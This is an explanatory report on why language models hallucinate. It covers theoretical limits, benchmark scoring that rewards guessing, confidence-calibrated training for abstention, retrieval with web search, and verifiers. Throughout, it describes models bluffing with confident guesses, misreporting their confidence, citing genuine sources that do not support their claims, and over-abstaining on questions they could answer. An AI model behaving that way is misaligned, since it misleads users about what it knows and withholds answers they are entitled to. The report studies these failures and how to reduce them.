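*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) combines the diagonal argument with other arguments and concludes that hallucination is intrinsic to systems that learn to answer open-ended questions. Its printed proof that every model fails on infinitely many prompts contains a slip. For prompt *k*, the proof uses model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always model *k*, so it establishes only one failure per model. The version by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.

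Their argument from undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, is stronger because the correct answers aren't chosen to defeat the model. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Programmers do ask this kind of question, such as whether a loop will end. If a model gave wrong answers about only finitely many programs, someone could add a table of corrections, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. But the proof applies only to models that answer every time. A tool that runs the program for an hour, reports that it stops if it has stopped, and otherwise replies "I don't know" is never wrong.

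Mohsin and colleagues also argue that models can't learn enough arbitrary facts. For *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts, they state that an error of at most ε, with 99% confidence, requires a number of training examples on the order of (*m*/ε²) × ln(*m*/0.01). This covers all *m* facts simultaneously, not the typical question, and the difference is large. Take a million equally common facts and a model that memorizes what it sees and guesses the rest:

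| Goal | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong on 1% of typical questions | about 3.9 million |
| Right about every fact, with 99% probability | about 18 million |
| Formula with ε = 1%, taking its unstated constant as one | about 184 billion |

After 3.9 million examples, the model would still be wrong about some 10,000 facts, but it would answer 99 out of 100 user questions correctly. The formula gives a far larger number of examples than even the stricter goal needs, because the proof calculates a sufficient number and then presents it as necessary. Some real facts are more common than others, which widens the gap between learning all of them and answering the typical question. The rarest facts take very long to appear in training, but people seldom ask about them.

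### Errors that need no proof

Some sources of error are obvious without a theorem. Abstaining helps most with one of them, problems that are too hard to compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of a certain length in a two-letter alphabet. At 50 letters there are about 10¹⁵ strings, too many for any chatbot to write out. Kalai and colleagues consider a request to decrypt a message without the key. If the cipher is secure, a model can do no better than guess, so answering "I don't know" avoids an error without withholding anything the model could have supplied. Such problems are difficult to recognize, because a question that looks simple to a person may be very hard to compute.

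Ambiguous questions can cause a different kind of error, in which the model may correctly answer a question the user didn't mean to ask. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about cellphones. Their theorem excludes such cases because nothing in the prompt or the reply reveals the mistake. The model could avoid the mistake by abstaining or by asking which kind of phone the user meant, and asking would let it go on to answer the question. Both require the model to detect the second meaning. A model that abstained whenever a second meaning was conceivable would answer very few questions.

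Facts that changed after training are harder still, because the training data can justify the model's confidence in an answer that is now wrong. If a model was trained on thousands of pages that name Keir Starmer as prime minister, nothing in those pages shows that Andy Burnham has replaced him. Mohsin and colleagues cite earlier studies finding that more than half of time-sensitive facts in fast-moving fields can go out of date within six months. Abstaining when uncertain does not prevent these errors. A model could instead decline every question whose answer might have changed since its training ended, but it would then withhold many answers that are still correct. The question database has the same weakness. Its entry for the chemical symbol for gold would stay correct, but its entry for the prime minister would become false at the handover unless somebody updated it.

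A model that abstains when unsure can still repeat false claims from its sources. Mohsin and colleagues cite estimates that 2–3% of the factual claims in common collections of web text are demonstrably false, and they argue that such errors keep the hallucination rate above some minimum no matter how much data a model has. That does not follow where correct versions of a claim outnumber the false one. Suzuki and colleagues observe that their result essentially holds as long as the most frequent answer in the training data is acceptable. A model also has grounds to abstain when sources disagree, but not when a falsehood is widespread and seldom contradicted, or when the only page that mentions a person gives the wrong birthday.

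## Can models be trained to say that they do not know?

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline every question it would otherwise get wrong, but the usual way of scoring answers encourages it to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing, which beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams that don't deduct marks for mistakes, and they argue that this kind of scoring is why hallucination persists after post-training.

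Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" affects models during training and again when developers choose which ones to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which any response without the correct number earns zero, so declining to answer never scores better than a wrong answer. Benchmarks scored the same way then make models that guess look better than models that decline.

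Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" could score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

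Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues point out that, of the two OpenAI models from 2025 compared earlier, o4-mini is more accurate on SimpleQA than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%), despite making almost three times as many errors (75% against 26%). The newer model abstains far more often (52% against 1%), and seems to do so mostly on questions it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had declined another 51 questions in every hundred at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini gave only two fewer right answers than o4-mini. The comparison is rough because the two models don't have the same knowledge.

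### A stated penalty for errors

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target*, *t*, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

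The table shows the result of applying this rule to an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and then the two OpenAI models' new scores per hundred SimpleQA questions.

| Target *t* | Penalty per error | Expected score at 80% confidence | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −651 | −212 |

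One version of the paper misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The rescoring is somewhat unfair to both models, since nobody told them about a penalty. Still, even the more cautious model would have done better at *t* = 0.5 by declining every question, because only 46% of its answers were right.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the test must state the penalty and that the main benchmarks must adopt it, not just specialized hallucination tests. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas an unstated penalty favors a cautious model under one examiner and a bold model under another. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its accuracy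 and error rate across penalty levels, without asking it for a numerical probability.

### The trade between risk and coverage

Raising the target reduces errors but also makes the model withhold right answers. Suppose a model sorts 100 questions by confidence into five groups of 20. If it answered everything, it would get 19, 17, 13, 7 and 2 right, going from the most confident group to the least. Suppose too that its confidence in each group matches its success rate there, so it answers only the groups whose success rate exceeds the target. *Risk* here means the share of given answers that are wrong.

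| Target *t* | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58 | 42 | 42% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 49 | 11 | 18% | 9 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 22 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 39 |

Declining to answer in the two least certain groups avoids 31 errors and gives up only nine right answers. Going from there to a target of 0.9 avoids only ten more errors and gives up another 30 right answers.

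All this depends on the model's confidence ranking right answers above wrong ones. If its confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, each group would contain about 42% errors, and the risk would stay at 42% however many questions the model declined. It would still give fewer wrong answers overall, so a lower error rate across all questions doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at recognizing what it doesn't know. *I-CALM* (2026) tests for this by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. If most of these forced guesses are wrong, the model abstained on the right questions. If they are about as accurate as its voluntary answers, the model only answered fewer questions.

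### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to improve the ranking is to train the model to state its confidence and to reward it for doing so accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. In general, if the chance is *p*, the model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

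Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail this last test. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an honest answer at 50% confidence scores about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, left a gap of 37 percentage points. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points, with accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training. On six other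 question sets, the gap was 46 points with ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but confidence that is off by 21 points is still a poor guide to when the model should abstain.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from confidence targets. Averaging a rescaled version of the target-based reward over all targets *t* from 0 to 1 gives exactly *c* − (*q* − *c*)². Training with this reward in effect prepares a model for every target at once, and a simple rule then withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's target.

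A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics solved 39.5% of a set of 100 very hard competition problems, against 68% for GPT-5, but it was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. Chance would be 50%.

The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the same model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56% before the training, while GPT-5 reached 84%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 82 points to 46, which is still very large for a model that answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues describe this as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two leading models of 2025. The comparison holds for Gemini, which had a gap of 45 points, but Grok's gap was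 much smaller, at 31.

### One model for every target

Wu and colleagues also tried the more direct method of stating a random target in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty. It failed, as the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, and too often even when the prompt set no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced this failure to the way the training algorithm scales rewards. For each question, the algorithm samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. Wrong answers and abstentions receive −1 and 0 at *t* = 0.5, and −9 and 0 at *t* = 0.9. After scaling, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect. The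 target makes a difference only if a group of responses includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups did.

He and colleagues dropped the division. The large penalties at high targets then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at those targets while keeping the break-even confidence at *t*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions and tested them on eight benchmarks.

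When the target stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model answered fell from about 81% to 51%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%, and right answers from 55% to 41%. The model clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy stayed well below the 90% requested in the strictest prompt.

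The larger model came much closer on average. Across all questions pooled together, its accuracy fell short of the target by only 0.1 percentage points, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. But the pooled figure hides large differences between subjects:

| Test | Accuracy with no abstention | Average shortfall from target |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0.0 points |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 0.0 points |
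| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience (difficult facts) | 20.0% | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 36.8 points |

The model met its targets on competition problems that it usually got wrong, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. On SimpleQA Verified, a model with ordinary training, which ignores the target, fell short by 37.2 points, almost the same as the model with the new training. The new training made the model decline more of these questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate, so its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. He et al. suggest that errors on such tests mostly reflect missing facts, which leaves little for the model to sort into right and wrong answers. A model that recognized that it lacked the facts would have declined nearly every question.

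The result matters for the hallucinations that the statistical lower bound describes, because those involve obscure facts that training data leave out. A model can check a mathematical solution, for example by looking for contradictions between steps, but an invented birthday looks just like a real one. GPT-5's 84% on SimpleQA suggests that larger models can do better, and the models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. The experiments therefore show that the reward schemes work, but they are weak evidence of how well the best models could learn to abstain.

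### Knowing too little and refusing too much

Abstention can become harder as a model learns more. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline, but one that has learned some must determine whether it has learned enough to answer. They argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. Even so, each new subject that a model partly learns adds borderline questions.

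Excessive abstention comes partly from how models are trained. If a model abstains in every sampled response, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't change its behaviour and it can get stuck abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, counters this by setting a separate reward for each question. Before training, it estimates how often the model gets the question right, and it bases the reward for abstaining on the chance of failure. In the simplest version, if the model gets a question right 80% of the time, abstaining gives a reward of 0.2, while answering gives 0.8 on average. The method also adds a penalty if the model starts to collapse into a single behaviour.

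A perfectly calibrated model can also seem to refuse too much. In the invented example above, the model declines 80 questions at a target of 0.9 and would have answered 39 of them correctly. A user who looked up the answers afterwards might reasonably think it too cautious, although it did what the target required. No training method can eliminate these lost correct answers without improving the model's knowledge or its judgment of that knowledge. The right target depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a developer who picks one setting for everybody will annoy some users and mislead others.

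An unsure model can often give a more useful response than a bare "I don't know." If it doesn't know an exact birthday, it might still know enough to say "sometime in autumn." Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a long answer, so that software can highlight the doubtful steps and leave the rest readable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions, and rewards it further if its explanation matches a reference clarification, so that the user learns what information was missing.

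People may still prefer a confident reply. According to *TIAR* (2026), training on human ratings favours responses that sound confident, at the expense of factual accuracy. If so, a developer who penalizes errors in one stage of post-training may partly undo the effect by training on human ratings in another. The pressure to sound confident would be strongest in casual use, where users notice every refusal but seldom discover that a fluent answer was false.

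### Have the main benchmarks changed?

By October 2026, researchers had used error penalties in many experiments and some new tests, but there was little sign that the leading benchmarks had adopted them. He and colleagues used GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey, but applied their own score to penalize errors. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reported that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still gave no credit for declining to answer. It calls these four the dominant benchmarks, which is doubtful for such old tests, so its finding is weak evidence about the newest leaderboards.

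Some new tests penalize wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates commercial products that answer from a collection of documents, deducts four points for each one, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence. It does not tell the products about the penalty. This is a sensible way to measure how they behave for customers, but it differs from the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which the test states the confidence target so that a model can adjust to it.

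Partial credit for abstaining can also fail to discourage guessing. *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in a picture, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, zero for a wrong answer whatever the model's stated confidence, and a score equal to that confidence for a right answer. A model that answers therefore scores best by always claiming 100% confidence. Because there are only two possible answers besides abstaining, a random guess with full confidence earns 0.5 points on average, twice the credit for abstaining. A model trained on this score would learn to guess and to exaggerate its confidence.

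Developers can train models to guess less even while benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and then publicized the comparison as progress. A company can accept a slightly lower accuracy score if it expects customers to care more about having fewer errors.

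## How much do retrieval and web search reduce error?

Training models to abstain worked worst on obscure facts, because the models lacked those facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies them by fetching documents when a user asks a question, and the model then answers from those documents. The documents may come from a private collection, such as a company's manuals, or from the open web.

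Web search greatly reduces error on short factual questions. The two small OpenAI models compared earlier answered fewer than a quarter of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. GPT-5-thinking, a larger model, answers 95.1% correctly with web search, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the highest possible score, because an estimated 3% of the test's questions are faulty. Much more error remains on harder questions.

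### From question to citation

When someone asks a chatbot whether a village library will be open next Easter Monday, the model first turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out the village or the holiday, as "library opening hours" does, it will return pages about other libraries or ordinary Mondays.

The search engine then looks for matching passages. Some engines match words. Others convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and pick the passages closest to the query. Neither method can find a notice that exists only on a poster in the library window. Matching by meaning can also return last year's Easter notice instead of this year's, because the two are almost identical.

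Next, the system ranks the passages it has found and keeps only the top ones, so it may discard the right one. For example, *HalluHard* checks answers with a program that is itself a retrieval system. The program collects five search results at a time for up to five rounds, typically opens no more than two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps only the roughly 1,500 words closest in meaning to the claim it is checking.

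The model now has to read the passages, but search tools often return a snippet instead of the whole page, and the line about public holidays may be in a footnote outside the snippet. Even with the whole page, the model may miss the footnote. Its answer also mixes what it has read with what it learned in training. If the page lists only normal hours, the model may add a plausible sentence about Easter. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes how Vectara, a software company, has tracked such additions since 2023. Because existing detectors had limitations, the company has since built a new detection method around examples labelled by people. Older figures for this kind of error are therefore rough.

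Finally, the model cites a source. It may link to the library's home page for a sentence it wrote from memory, and a reader who sees the link will probably assume the page supports the sentence.

In *agentic* search, the model uses the first results to choose whether to search again, reword the query or open another page. This can correct for a bad query or a poor ranking, but it can't find information that isn't online.

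### How the errors add up

A simple formula separates failures to find the right passage from failures to use it:

error rate = (1 − *h*) × *g* + *h* × *u*

Here *h* is the chance that the right passage reaches the model, *g* is the error rate when it does not, and *u* is the error rate when it does. As an invented example, suppose *h* = 0.9, *g* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.05. Out of 100 questions, the search fails on 10, and the model answers 6 of those wrongly. It also gets 4.5 of the other 90 wrong, for an error rate of 10.5%. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how improving each part changes the error rate.

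| System | *h* | *g* | *u* | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10.5% |
| Better search | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 6.1% |
| More abstention after a failed search | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.1% |
| Both, and more faithful use of passages | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.2% |

Better search and more abstention each remove nearly half of the errors, but combining them removes hardly any more than abstention alone. Almost all the errors that remain after that come from passages the model was given. Even with a perfect search engine, this system would have an error rate of 5%.

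The three quantities also affect one another. Facts that are hard to find are often hard to remember, so as search improves, its remaining failures are likely to be on the most obscure questions, and *g* may rise.

Published values of *g* vary a lot. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), a test by an industry analyst, asked models 204 questions about a figure missing from the document they had been given. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. If every miss was an invention, *g* ranged from zero to about 0.19. This is a single test, and only the top score is for an agent, so the ranking matters less than the finding that some recent models rarely invent evidence when the document lacks the figure.

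Models seem to handle real but obscure subjects worse than made-up ones. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to decline the questions about made-up items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. The benchmark's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, attributes this to the traces that obscure items leave in the training data, which make a question seem answerable, so the model fills in the missing details with likely ones. A search that returns a page or two on the general subject, but not the answer, may well have the same effect.

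### Web search on difficult questions

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. Another language model, playing the user, writes follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

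In law, research and medicine, the checking program picks out individual claims and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. In coding, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and five claims from each reply, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. They checked all 600 coding responses.

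They tested two models with and without search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers. As The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* points out, the search tools were the standard agentic ones that each company offers to developers, not specialized products for lawyers or doctors. These are the hallucination rates in percent:

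| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Both models improved greatly in research and medicine, where a published document usually shows whether an answer is correct. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding, but increases this small could be due to chance in samples of this size.

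Reasoning did lower GPT-5.2's rate in law, from 46.4% to 33.5%, without any search. Many of the legal questions are exam problems. One is whether a witness may testify that the defendant talked, the night before the alleged crime, about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. For that question, the rule of evidence may be harder to apply than to find.

Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not support it, so the best system's 30% average does not measure how often ordinary chatbot answers are wrong. The average also combines a rate per claim in three subjects with a rate per response in the fourth. The comparison probably overstates how much search helps, because a model without search must recall titles and details from memory to cite sources, which few users would ask it to do.

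The checking program makes mistakes too. On more than 120 claims from research conversations, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was correct, but only 87.9% about whether the content was supported. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. The measured rates could therefore be several points too high or too low. They also describe models from late 2025, which both companies have since replaced.

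### Real references, unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims that had a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported content fell by more percentage points but by a smaller proportion (65% against 82%), and it was still more than four times as common as faulty references.

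Many claims fail on both counts, since a source that does not exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate shows how many claims cited a genuine source that did not support them:

| Model, research questions | Faulty reference | Genuine source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
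| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's faulty references, but nearly half of its claims still misrepresented a genuine source, almost the same share as before. These errors are harder for a user to notice because the link works and the title looks right. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, with the correct details, for the claim that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact requires answers that do not change over time.

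Part of the explanation is that a reference is much easier to find than the full text of the paper. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but its detailed findings are often only in the full text, which is usually a PDF. The models could not open PDFs directly from the search results, though the checking program could. A model might have seen only a title and an abstract and filled in the rest from memory or by guessing. The search had found the right document but not the right passage, so *h* was lower than one would estimate from the number of genuine references.

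This cause looks fixable, since software can already open PDFs. Fixing it might not close the whole gap, though. Claude Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopedia-type sources than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in content failures between the two. If so, some of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to read rather than from reading more carefully, and a researcher who needs the original papers would benefit less from it.

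### How errors return in later turns

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, each time it replies, so it can reuse a wrong reference from its first answer as if it were established. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later, so this repetition may explain only part of the increase.

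A new search may not correct such an error. If the first reply attributed a finding to the wrong paper, the user may believe it and ask a follow-up question based on it, and the model will search for more about the wrong paper. Starting a new conversation removes the mistake from the model's input, but users have no reason to do this unless they suspect one.

In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinations. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room to make things up.

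### Conflicting and polluted sources

The formula treats every search as finding either the right passage or nothing useful, but a search can also return a wrong passage that looks right. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which web search gives conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models that do not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4.1, get almost nothing right on the hardest set. Because that set targets questions that such models fail, their scores do not show that these questions are common.

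Misleading pages weaken abstention in particular. The system in the table that abstains after most failed searches has an error rate of 5.5%. Suppose one in five of its failed searches returns a convincing but wrong page, and the system always repeats the wrong answer. Its *g* would rise from 0.1 to 0.28 and its error rate to 7.3%. Training the model to report its confidence more honestly would not help much, because the page supports its answer.

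Some of the wrong pages are out of date, such as those that name Keir Starmer as prime minister. A system can resolve conflicts between older and newer pages by checking the dates and preferring the newer ones. Falsehoods that many sites have copied from one another are harder to deal with, because all the pages a model compares may repeat the same error.

Language models also add to the false information that searches retrieve. A system that retrieves one of the scientific papers with fabricated references, mentioned earlier, finds an apparently respectable source for a work that does not exist. Searching for that work's title would return the same paper, which would seem to confirm that the work is real. Such references were still too rare to cause much of the error that users see, but they were becoming more common, and better search engines would help only if they could recognize the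 fabrications.

### What a better search can and cannot fix

Retrieval gives optimists a strong argument. The statistical lower bound on error comes from facts missing from the training data, and a system that can look up a birthday does not need to have memorized it. The same is true of appointments, prices and court rulings from after training. Retraining a large model takes months, but a search engine can index a new page within hours. With retrieval, the bound matters mainly for facts the system can't look up, such as a birthday that was never published.

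Search also narrows the differences between models. FACTS, a benchmark from Google, tests recall from memory in one part and answering with a search tool in another. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

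The scores of the best and worst of these models differ by 46 points when they answer from memory and by 11 points when they can search. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns does not measure exactly how much search adds. Hacks/Hackers also advises some skepticism because Google made the benchmark and its own model comes first, although Google keeps some of the questions private and accepts models from other companies.

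There is also plenty of room for improvement, because developers can let models run more searches, open more file types and reread a source before citing it. Fan and colleagues expect that more computation when answering, along with better retrieval and reading of documents, can reduce errors in detailed answers with citations. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. Repeated searching also has limits. If each search independently had a 90% chance of finding the right passage, two searches would find it 99% of the time, but a second search can't find a page that is missing from the index.

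Search also doesn't help much when the problem is something other than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may not prevent miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

Their main objection is that their argument about guessing applies equally to models with search. When a search fails to produce a confident answer, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. In the invented example above, the starting system always answers, and it gets 89.5 questions in 100 right and 10.5 wrong. Suppose the abstaining system uses the same search engine and reaches *g* = 0.1 by declining, at random, five out of every six questions on which the search fails. It makes only 5.5 errors, but it loses some lucky guesses and gets about 86.2 right. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would score it more than three points lower, although it makes about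 half as many mistakes. If the test deducted one point for each error, the abstaining system would score higher, with 80.7 points to 79.0.

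## How much can tools and verifiers catch?

Software can do tasks that language models do badly. For example, one line of code can count the letters in a word, which a web search would not help a model do. Software can also check a model's output. A *verifier* is any program, model or person that checks an output before someone uses it. Some verifiers guarantee that an answer is right in a precise sense, while others only make a right answer more likely.

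### From calculators to citation checks

The strongest checks come from exact tools, such as calculators, database lookups and programs that a model writes and runs. The model writes a calculation or query, separate software runs it, and the model uses the result in its answer. The result is right for the input the tool received, but the model may have chosen the wrong input. For example, €800 at 3% annual interest, compounded monthly, grows to €929.29 in five years. If the model enters the formula for yearly compounding instead, the calculator will evaluate it correctly and return €927.42. A database also returns exactly what it holds, but the entry may be out of date or describe another person with the same name.

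A proof checker extends this exactness to whole arguments. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how language-model agents formalized a result from quantum complexity theory. People therefore still had to compare the formal statement with the original by hand.

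Such mistakes are common even among specialists. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They reviewed each translation in depth, but a later audit by AI models still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other papers, the audit found missing assumptions, mostly trivial, that made the published theorem false as written. In one of those theorems, a positive number is supposed to be at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is zero.

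Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody chose. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but fails for 2100. Passing a test also guarantees nothing if the test's expected result is wrong.

For a citation checker, finding out whether a cited paper exists is mostly a matter of looking it up. Deciding whether the paper supports a claim is harder because it requires a judgment about meaning. The checking program that Fan and colleagues used agreed with people less often about support than about existence. Even the check for existence is often skipped. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an analysis of biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, in which one in 277 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

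### Asking the same model again

When a model is guessing, asking again may produce a different guess, as it did with the three dates for Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. The method samples several answers to a question and sorts them into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" thus count as the same answer. In the simplest version, where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, the semantic entropy is:

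*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

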